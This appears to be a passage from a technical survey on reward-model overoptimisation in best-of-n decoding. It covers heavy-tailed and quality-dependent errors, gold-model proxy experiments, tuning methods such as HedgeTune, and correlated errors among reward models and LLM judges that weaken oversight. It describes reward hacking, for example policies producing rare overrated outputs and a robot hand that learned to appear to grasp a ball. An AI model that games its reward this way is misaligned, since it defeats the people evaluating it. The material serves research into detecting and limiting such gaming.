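How often very large errors occur also matters. If errors are normally distributed, a very high proxy score most likely reflects both good quality and an error that raises the score. But a distribution can be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. A very high score then most likely reflects one enormous error and carries almost no information about quality.

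*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens to average quality when only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold are kept and the threshold rises without limit. If error and quality are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality returns to its level before selection. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. The paper also proves that a cap on KL divergence does not protect against heavy tails, because a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward by very rarely producing an extremely overrated output.

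*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options. With normal errors, this correlation fades towards zero extremely slowly. With power-law errors whose tail is thicker than the goal's, it becomes negative, so among the top scorers a higher score means a worse option on average. The paper's rough rule for thick-tailed errors is that even a measure that correlates at 0.99 with the goal should not be used to select more narrowly than the top 14%, which is about what best-of-6 does on average.

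Reward models do not seem to have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with the Starling 7B reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. The results for random strings of tokens were less clear. They also searched directly for high-reward text, and the best they found scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33. This text was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Best-of-n reaches 13 nats when n is well over a million. These tests measure the whole score and not the error separately, though a light-tailed score with a heavy-tailed error would be an odd coincidence.

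### Errors that depend on quality

Light tails do not explain the falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the assumption of independence is wrong. In their example, errors are normal and average zero at every level of quality, yet selection stops working. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and the proxy scores all other responses perfectly.

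A proxy score of 2 can come from a response that good or from a mediocre one with a lucky error. The calculated average quality is about 0.87 at a proxy score of 2 but only 0.45 at a score of 3, because excellent responses become rare much faster than lucky mediocre ones. Kwa and colleagues state that average quality tends to 0 as the score grows. The limit is actually 1, because responses at the top of the noisy range need the smallest errors to reach a high score. Their point still holds, because average quality stays bounded, whereas with independent errors of the same kind it would grow without limit.

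The damage is worse if the proxy is noisiest on bad responses. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n can then do worse than random selection, even with normal errors. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. Best-of-n can fail despite high accuracy because it depends heavily on the highest-scoring responses. At n = 64, about 47% of selected responses come from the top 1% by proxy score, which has little influence on accuracy over all pairs.

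Gui and colleagues express this with a curve Q(u), the average true quality of responses whose proxy score is at percentile u. The expected true quality under best-of-n is the average of Q(u) weighted by n·u^(n−1), the density of the selected response's percentile. It can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, and the n at which it starts to fall depends on how close to the top percentile Q starts to fall. Replacing Q(u) with the gold model's average error at percentile u gives the gold model's bias at each n. The gold model is unbiased at every n if its average error is zero at every percentile of the proxy score.

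Gui and colleagues found few declines on real responses, using sets of 32 per prompt from tasks with checkable answers. All the failures occurred in code generation. On mathematics problems with 256 responses each, none of four reward models showed a statistically supported decline when it scored the question and answer together. When one of them scored only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256. So for moderate n and checkable tasks, the normal model's prediction of steady improvement is often about right. The results are weaker evidence about open-ended chat, where quality has no answer key.

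### A rare error that both models share

Steady improvement at small n can hide a rare failure. We can add one flaw to the example with all variances equal to 1 and r = 0. One response in 200 has a feature that makes both the proxy and the gold model score it 10 points too high, though its true quality is no different from that of other responses. If such a response is among the n candidates, it almost always gets the highest proxy score.

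| n | Chance that the candidates include a flawed response | Gain in true quality | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.7% | 1.15 | 1.87 |
| 64 | 27.4% | 1.22 | 3.91 |
| 256 | 72.3% | 0.73 | 7.91 |

True quality improves slightly from n = 16 to n = 64 and then drops, while the gold score more than quadruples over the whole range. A gold model without the flaw would show the true gains, including the drop. The overstatement factor is no longer fixed either. It grows from about 1.6 at n = 16 to almost 11 at n = 256.

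A researcher who checks the two models' errors on 100 ordinary responses has a 61% chance of seeing no flawed response. The researcher would then estimate r = 0, even though the gold scores at n = 256 would be almost entirely error.

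## Experiments that let a large reward model stand in for people

Measuring how quality changes with the strength of selection takes many human judgements. Distinguishing a win rate of 52% from 50% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 10,000 comparisons, and plotting a curve takes that many at each selection strength. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense in 2022 by using a reward model in place of people, and later papers have often copied their design.

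### A reward model that defines the truth

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. A language model wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. The gold model scored both responses in each of 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model's output against each proxy, with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

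They shifted the scores so that the unsteered model averages 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold gain of 1 therefore equals one standard deviation of the gold score.

### The curve for best-of-n

For best-of-n, the average gold score followed a simple law:

R = d(a − b·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy.

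The first term, a·d, is close to what the normal model in the previous section predicts, because every gain in that model is proportional to the expected maximum m(n), which stays near 1.3·d as n grows. If errors were normal and independent of quality, b would be about 0 and the gold score would rise almost linearly with d. The second term, −b·d², measures the departure from that line, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to extremal Goodhart.

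The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the highest gold score, but that is the position of the peak.) With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak lies at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
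| 1,407 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen samples already give 79% of the highest possible gain. The gain declines slowly beyond the peak and would not return to zero until n reached about 200 billion. The peak's location is also very sensitive to b, moving from about 1,400 samples to about 180,000 when b drops from 0.2 to 0.15.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the law after seeing data up to n = 1,000. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, and the law predicted the new gold scores well. Such advance predictions are rare in this literature. This one extrapolated less than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, though, because d grew only from 2.4 to 3.2. The team could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

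Reinforcement learning followed a different law, R = d(a − b·log d), which probably fails near d = 0 because its slope there is infinite. For both methods, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and larger proxies reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

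### What the design leaves out

One of the paper's sample questions is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence that calls a pothole "a structural vulnerability", which scored 0.55. The pothole answer therefore counts as better in this experiment, though most people who know the riddle would prefer "A sponge".

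These experiments treat the gold model's scores as true quality, so they assume its error against people is zero. In the notation of the previous section, the gold score is g = q + e₂, true quality plus the gold model's error. A proxy trained on gold labels learns to predict g, including all of e₂. Its score is p = q + e₂ + e, where e is its error in imitating the gold model. If q, e₂ and e are normal and independent, selecting on p raises the gold score by 1 + Var(e₂)/Var(q) times as much as it raises true quality. If Var(e₂) is half of Var(q), a gold gain of 1.5 corresponds to a true gain of 1, and nothing in the experiment can reveal the difference.

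This design measures a proxy's disagreement with the gold model but omits the gold model's disagreement with people, which can be as large. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied the same design to creative writing. Their gold model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as preferred. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. One of their proxies, with 4 billion parameters, agreed with the gold model on 83.2%. If the proxy's disagreements with the gold model were unrelated to the gold model's disagreements with the votes, the proxy would agree with the votes on only about 69% of pairs.

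Gold labels also contain no noise. Annotators often disagree about close cases, but the gold label always goes to the higher-scoring response, however small the margin. Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random, found the results noisier and went back to fixed labels. Khalaf and colleagues later trained proxies on gold labels with 25% random noise and saw more pronounced overoptimisation, so clean labels probably make overoptimisation look milder than it is with human data.

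The proxies and the gold model in the 2022 experiment are all GPT-3 models, and the proxies learned from pairs written by the kind of language model whose output they later scored. A public reward model has neither advantage when it guides a different kind of language model from the one that wrote its training data.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their set-up is that it does not capture the gap between labels and what people actually want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. They also warn that the results might not transfer to real settings if reward models are substantially correlated with each other. They report experiments only in the InstructGPT setting, but mention seeing visually similar results in WebGPT, a question-answering system.

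### Do shapes and rankings carry over to people?

The usual defence of the design, as given in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that a small reward model imitating a large one simulates a large reward model imitating people. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that experimenters generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxy for the same reason, since human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture. On this view, the size of a gain in gold reward means little, but the shape of the curve and the ranking of methods should hold for people too.

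How well the gold curve matches the shape of the true curve depends on how the gold model's error grows with selection. If the error is always the same share of the gold gain, the true curve is a scaled-down copy with its peak in the same place. In the example with a = 1 and b = 0.2, if the average error instead grows by 0.2 for each unit of d, the true gain is d(0.8 − 0.2·d). This peaks at 0.80 when d = 2, or about 150 samples. The gold curve peaks at about 1,400 samples, where the true gain is 0.75. With an error of this kind, the gold curve has the right general shape, and choosing n from it gives far too many samples but loses little quality.

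Human ratings give some support for using a large reward model in place of people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes best-of-n experiments, with up to 2,048 summaries per post, that tested whether optimising a metric leads to output that people rate highly. Quality degraded much faster when selecting by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, than when selecting by a reward model. The paper also reports that at equal average reward, people rated summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning about equally, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the original model. Gao and colleagues found much the same pattern with gold scores. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one task, and the 2020 paper does not show the data behind its comparison of the two methods.

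A more recent attempt to predict human-rated gains is of little use for best-of-n. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) checked its predictions only for small shifts in the output, up to 0.10 on its scale. Only four of its 2,101 best-of-n results with n between 2 and 64 fell within that range, and even best-of-2 had a median shift of 0.166 to 0.193. The paper's test with reward models uses a second reward model as the target, and the paper describes this as "not a human-evaluated RLHF validation".

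The shape of the gold-score curve varies even among experiments that use a gold model. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on labels from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell with some proxies, fell from the start with others, and in a few cases fell or stayed flat and then rose. Gao's law with positive a and b produces only the curve that rises and then falls.

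A gold model's ranking of different kinds of proxy is harder to defend, because the gold model may favour the proxy whose errors most resemble its own. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a gold model to rank three kinds of proxy, each of which selected from up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its own selections the highest scores of the three, but the gold model ranked them lowest. The paper calls this strong evidence that the Bradley–Terry model has a problem. However, the gold model and the proxies may also share training data, since the gold model's name refers to the Unified-Feedback dataset and the proxies appear to have learned from part of it.

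Raychev and colleagues give a clearer example of the difficulty. They compared two kinds of proxy judge, one that states directly which of two stories is better and one that first writes out its reasoning. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on fixed pairs of stories. They then used both kinds to train language models. In seven of eight matched settings, the models trained with direct judges wrote better stories by the gold model's ratings. Training changes the weights, so this is not decoding-time alignment, but the gold model measures the result in the same way.

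The gold model is itself a direct judge. It belongs to the same Qwen3 family as all the proxies, and Raychev and colleagues used its training method for the direct judges but not for the reasoning judges, so it might prefer the direct judges' results for reasons unrelated to story quality. They present the ranking as conditional on their gold model, and a limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive overall. If the ranking is uncertain under a different learned judge, there is little reason to assume that it holds for people.

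Rankings can also depend on when optimisation stops. A language model optimised with a trained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a peak gold rating of 803, on a scale like that used in chess, but fell to 501 by step 460. A model optimised with an untrained judge of the same size was at 542 by then. The trained judge therefore ranks higher when peak ratings are compared, but lower at the last step.

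Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation. Raychev's results suggest that accuracy on fixed pairs is a poor guide to this robustness across different kinds of judge. The defence makes it plausible that human ratings would also rise and then fall under strong selection, but a ranking of methods has to be checked separately.

### Softer versions of best-of-n

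Gao and colleagues used the gold score only to measure results. Khalaf and colleagues also used it to decide how strongly to select on the proxy score. Their procedure, HedgeTune, applies to best-of-n and two softer methods.

Soft best-of-n, a method from earlier work, draws n responses as usual, then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the response's proxy score and λ sets how strongly the score counts. At λ = 0, all n responses are equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In the leap-year example from the first section, best-of-4 always returns the fluent wrong answer. With λ = 1, soft best-of-4 returns it 52.6% of the time and one of the two correct answers 43.9% of the time.

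Khalaf and colleagues introduce Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of samples random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With μ = 3, it uses four samples on average. The method closely approximates the distribution with the highest average proxy reward for a given KL divergence. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the optimal distribution with the same average proxy reward.

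### HedgeTune

Applied to best-of-n, HedgeTune works as follows:

1. Generate a set of responses and obtain both a proxy score and a true reward for each.
2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, a number between 0 and 1.
3. For a trial value of n, calculate how the expected true reward would change if n rose slightly. This is the average of r(u)·(1/n + log u), where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u and each percentile has the weight n·u^(n−1) that best-of-n gives it.
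4. Search for the n at which this average is zero, and round it to a whole number.

The factor 1/n + log u is positive for percentiles above e^(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 12, this threshold is the 92nd percentile. Raising n slightly moves probability from responses below the threshold to responses above it. The average in step 3 is zero when the true reward gained from this shift equals the true reward lost.

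In the paper's toy example, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so it peaks at about the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the top. The expected true reward is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). On the paper's scale, where the best possible response scores 1, it rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at n = 12, then falls to 0.32 at n = 80. The condition in step 4 gives n = √156, or about 12.5, and n = 12 and n = 13 give the same expected true reward.

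The zero in step 4 can also be a minimum. If the true reward first falls and then rises, as it did with a few of the AlpacaRM proxies, the search would find the worst value of n. It is therefore worth comparing the result with weaker and stronger settings. For soft best-of-n there is no guarantee of a single peak, and Khalaf and colleagues report numerical instability with simple estimates.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n with a tuned λ in two experiments. In the first, a language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, and a learned reward model supplied the true reward. They built the proxy from the same scores but reversed the order of the top responses. With the top 5% reversed, the tuned method beat plain best-of-n by about 10% once n reached around 50. This shows that tuning can correct for a known fault, which is much easier than correcting for an unknown one.

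The second experiment used the AlpacaRM proxies, each with 44 million parameters. Khalaf and colleagues trained them on 10,000 to 80,000 labelled pairs, with and without label noise, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When the gold score rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak and stayed almost level as n grew. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which gives the proxy no weight.

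These results show how much a user could gain with access to the gold score. They show less about human preferences, because AlpacaRM was used to label the proxies' training data, set the strength of selection and score the result. Khalaf and colleagues call the need for true rewards a main limitation of the method. They suggest getting these rewards from an LLM judge or from a more powerful reward model that takes too much compute to run on every response, but the "true reward" in step 1 is then another learned score.

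### Calibration with an answer key

A method from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL) tunes more settings at once but has a better source of truth. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine several language models and reward models, which they call experts. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". One language model generates n candidates, and every expert scores each candidate. A language model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the response, and a reward model's score is its reward. The system then chooses a candidate at random with probability proportional to

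exp(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ − s₁)

Here sᵢ is the score from expert i and wᵢ is its weight. The first expert generated the candidates, so subtracting s₁ avoids counting its influence twice. With one language model at w₁ = 1 and one reward model, the formula reduces to soft best-of-n.

To set the weights, the method samples candidates for a small number of prompts and gets a gold reward for each candidate. It then adjusts the weights step by step to raise the average gold reward of the chosen candidates, with an optional penalty for large weights. After that, the weights stay fixed and the system no longer needs gold rewards. Weights can be negative, so an expert that is usually wrong can count against the answers it favours.

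The gold reward in these experiments is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The first experiment used multiple-choice science questions with images and an artificial proxy that gave the right answer at a chosen rate. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino calibrated the weights on 200 questions and measured accuracy on 4,041 others. Without the proxy, the LLaVA-1.5-7B model was right 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when it always took the most likely answer. Calibrated combinations of the model and the proxy generally did better than either alone. When the proxy's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the rate for guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight. A restricted version that the paper describes as essentially HedgeTune reduced the proxy's weight to zero instead.

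The second experiment pooled four language models on grade-school mathematics problems, with 200 for calibration and 1,119 for testing. Phi-3.5-mini was the strongest model, with an accuracy of 81.5%, while Gemma-3-1B had an accuracy of 43.7%. When Gemma generated the answers, calibration gave Phi a weight of 33.9 and Gemma almost none. The pool usually beat best-of-n with any single expert. When Phi generated the answers, every method improved results only slightly.

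The gains here are in correct answers to questions not used for calibration. Gains measured by a learned gold model would be less reassuring, even with the same split. The method would still find weights that raise the gold score, but it could do so by favouring experts that share the gold model's mistakes. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino themselves warn that a misaligned calibration signal may amplify undesirable behaviour.

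A learned gold model is attractive for open-ended tasks because it saves human labor. Calibrating on 200 prompts with 200 candidates each requires 40,000 gold rewards. If the task has an answer key, these can be computed from 200 reference answers, but for an open-ended task human raters would have to read every response.

### Choosing a setting by its gold score

Choosing n, λ or a set of weights by gold score is selection on a learned score, so it inflates that score in the same way as best-of-n, except that the candidates are settings instead of responses.

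Suppose an experimenter tries ten settings that all have a true gain of 1.0. The gold model's average error varies between settings, because each setting favours somewhat different responses. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest gold score will be about 1.15 on average, which is 1.54 standard deviations too high. This excess is an example of the optimiser's curse. Retesting the settings on fresh prompts does not remove it, because the gold model makes the same average error on them.

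The error can also prevent a method designed to avoid overoptimisation from detecting it. In the previous section's example of a rare flaw that both models score too highly, true quality fell between n = 64 and n = 256 while the gold score kept rising. HedgeTune would find no peak in that range and recommend the larger n.

If an experiment defines truth as the gold score, it can tune on that score as long as the final test uses new prompts. A claim about human preference or correctness also needs a held-out judge. The proxy guides the output, the gold model is used to choose the guidance strength, and the held-out judge, which is used for neither, scores the result on new prompts. In the example with ten settings, a held-out judge whose errors are unrelated to those of the proxy and the gold model would measure the true gain of 1.0 on average. If the judge shared the gold model's errors,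 the measured gain would include part of the extra 0.15.

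## Errors that the guiding model and the judging model share

A held-out judge can still overrate an output for the same reasons as the reward model that guided decoding. The two may have learned from the same preference data or started from the same pretrained language model. Their annotators may have had the same habits, or one model may have learned from text or ratings that the other produced.

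### Where a shared error comes from

Annotators' habits can be hard to notice. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe an earlier project in which a language model trained on 60,000 comparisons between article summaries simply learned to copy opening sentences. The developers blamed labellers who, under time pressure, had favoured copied text as a quick guide to accuracy. A second reward model trained on the same labels would probably have learned to favour copying too, whatever language model it started from.

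It helps to split a reward model's error into independent parts. In this invented example, the error has a variance of 1. Annotators' habits contribute 0.3, the pretrained language model 0.3, the particular sample of comparisons 0.2, and the random seed for fine-tuning 0.2. (Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a pretrained language model into a reward model.) The correlation between two models' errors is then the sum of the parts they share:

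| How the judge differs from the guiding model | Parts they share | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New fine-tuning seed only | Habits, pretrained model, sample | 0.8 |
| Other half of the comparisons, new fine-tuning seed | Habits, pretrained model | 0.6 |
| New pretrained model, new fine-tuning seed | Habits, sample | 0.5 |
| New pretrained model, new comparisons from similar annotators | Habits | 0.3 |

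If quality has a variance of 1, a gold model trained only on the other half of the comparisons would still overestimate the true gain by 60%.

### Two halves of one dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes an early experiment with a judge trained on separate data. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They used reinforcement learning to optimise language models against a reward model from one half, then scored the results with reward models from the other. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case the two scores agreed closely early in training and later diverged, with the judging model giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust.

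The gap between the two reward models' scores reflects only the errors they do not share, which is why Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive. Eisenstein and colleagues add that both reward models came from language models pretrained on the same data, so the gap may understate their errors.

Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of their final model taken during training. The reward model predicted a much larger improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed. The crowdworkers held whole conversations with the snapshots, whereas the reward model had scored single replies to conversations that other models had written. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the gap to this difference, so not all of it was reward model error.

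Gleave and Irving suspected that reward models built from the same pretrained model are too alike. They fine-tuned groups of reward models from one language model, each with a new random final layer and a different random half of the data. If such models make different mistakes, they should disagree most where they are wrong. Gleave and Irving measured error against a gold model, which was another reward model trained on the full human dataset. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 at best. They suggested pretraining several language models instead, but did not try it.

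### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text used to train each model. They fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models. They repeated this at three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and for three tasks: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and summaries that are factually consistent with their source.

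The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out pairs. At the largest size, they matched the human label 71.4% of the time for Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between models. For dialogue, they matched it 69.2% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

Differences appeared once the reward models selected outputs. Each one chose the best of n responses, and the others scored its choices. The next table gives the average gain over a single random response for Reddit summaries, calculated from the scores reported for the largest reward models:

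| n | Gain according to the selecting model | According to models with the same pretraining seed | According to models with a different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

At n = 64, the measured gain was 17% larger when the judging reward models shared the selector's pretraining seed than when they had a different one. The two groups differed in no other way, so the extra 0.28 points must come from the shared pretraining run. The selector's own score exceeded the different-seed score by 0.53 points, and judging with a same-seed model revealed less than half of that excess. With the smaller reward models, it revealed less than a third. This supports the criticism of the split-data design, although the reward models in that design had at least learned from different comparisons.

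The remaining gain of 1.68 may not be real either. All 25 models have the same architecture and learned from the same human comparisons, so they may share errors that checking one model against another cannot reveal.

The ratios between the columns hardly change with n. The gain measured by models with a different seed is about 76% of the selector's gain at every n in the table, as the normal model predicts. These summaries show little sign, up to 64 samples, of the sudden divergence that a rare, extreme error in one model would cause.

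Two of the largest reward models with different pretraining seeds picked the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two with the same pretraining seed and 6% by chance. At every size, for both summaries and dialogue, models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Some of these disagreements are probably harmless, because the best two of 16 responses can be almost equally good.

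### What averaging the models gained

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that either had different pretraining seeds or shared a pretraining seed but had different fine-tuning seeds.

Each model can add an arbitrary constant C(x) to its scores for a prompt. This doesn't change which response has the highest mean score across models, but it can change which has the highest median or minimum. The training loss therefore included a small penalty, proportional to the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair, to pull the scores towards a common zero.

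Their main judge was T5-XXL, the larger reward model trained only for evaluation. The table shows how often it scored the selected response above one from the unsteered model when the ensembles used the mean:

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best-of-64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
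| | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best-of-32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed in every comparison. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds nearly matched a single 3-billion-parameter model on summaries and beat it on dialogue. Averaging the models' scores usually worked as well as more cautious methods, such as taking the minimum.

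Eisenstein and colleagues recognised that T5-XXL's errors might correlate with those of the reward models under test, because all had been trained on the same preference data. They therefore added a second judge, PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. It compared each steered response with an unsteered one eight times in each order, and they took the majority verdict. Because of the cost, they did this only for the largest reward models.

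With PaLM-2 as the judge, best-of-n responses selected by single reward models also did significantly worse than those selected by ensembles. For summaries, ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, but for dialogue there was no significant difference. Both dialogue responses in each comparison came from the same small PaLM-2 model, so any general bias toward PaLM-2 text should largely cancel.

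Eisenstein and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, where the two judges' results differed more. With PaLM-2 as the judge, there were more cases in which the win rate fell as the language model moved further from the original. The researchers conclude that a fine-tuned judge can overestimate performance when it was trained on the same preference data as the guiding model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, because the judges also differ in size, pretraining and method, but shared preference data would produce a difference in this direction.

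### Faults that every member rewarded

Even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. Using the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues cut the penalty for moving away from the original model from 0.1 to 0.01. The T5-XXL score for summaries fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the average of five reward models pretrained with different seeds.

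They then looked for specific faults and found five that no ensemble prevented, because its members all rewarded them:

- In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary had in common with its source also doubled.
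- Summaries optimised for factual consistency became shorter.
- Those summaries also contained fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong.

Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and optimisation amplified both preferences far beyond anything in the data. They had no such preference for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between good and bad, but can underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

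These five faults appeared after reinforcement learning, which can move a model much further than best-of-n. Best-of-n could still amplify the preference for lists. If 8% of a model's ordinary answers are lists, about 74% of sets of 16 answers will contain at least one list, so a reward model that strongly favours lists could select a list most of the time.

In the same experiments, the average rank correlation between reward models on Reddit summaries fell during reinforcement learning, especially when the penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds. The models can therefore disagree more about outputs in general while all rewarding the same few faults. An error correlation measured on ordinary outputs may overestimate the correlation on most steered outputs and greatly underestimate it on outputs with a fault that all the models reward.

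### Language models from different companies

A researcher who distrusts a related reward model can use an LLM judge from another company. Most of the evidence on how much this helps comes from outputs that nobody had selected or optimised for a high score.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs of models agreed in this way 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose at random among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

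Using a different company's model made little difference on Helm. According to the paper's regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer 60.2% of the time, and two from the same company 62.4%. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to 73.7% even when they come from different companies. An accurate judge is still preferable because it makes fewer errors, but its errors are more likely to match those of other accurate models.

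Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. If two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions, their expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their final choices. Among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

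Goel and colleagues also tested whether judges favour similar models. Nine language models judged free-text answers from other models without seeing the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). With accuracy controlled for, the correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the model under test was between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges. They do not claim that similarity causes the higher scores. Showing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

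Both papers treat the wrong options as equally tempting. A wrong option that would fool most people can also fool two unrelated models, so part of the measured agreement may come from the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. For someone using one model to check another, it makes no difference whether shared errors come from the questions or the training.

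Forecasting gives similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These results are harder to interpret because some correlation is unavoidable. All forecasters who think an event unlikely err in the same direction if it happens.

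### Judges that favour related text

Self-preference is a language model's tendency to rate its own text higher than the text deserves. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises work by Panickssery and colleagues in which models recognised and favoured their own outputs, and the preference was stronger in models that recognised them better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early tests confused self-preference with quality, since a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers to those of a much weaker one. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines existing evidence and finds that language models share a preference for text written by language models, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If so, replacing one LLM judge with another would not remove the bias towards model-written text.

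Self-preference matters less for decoding-time alignment than for ranking different chatbots, because the steered and unsteered responses usually come from the same language model. A bigger concern is that the guiding reward model may have learned the judge's preferences and may steer the output towards them.

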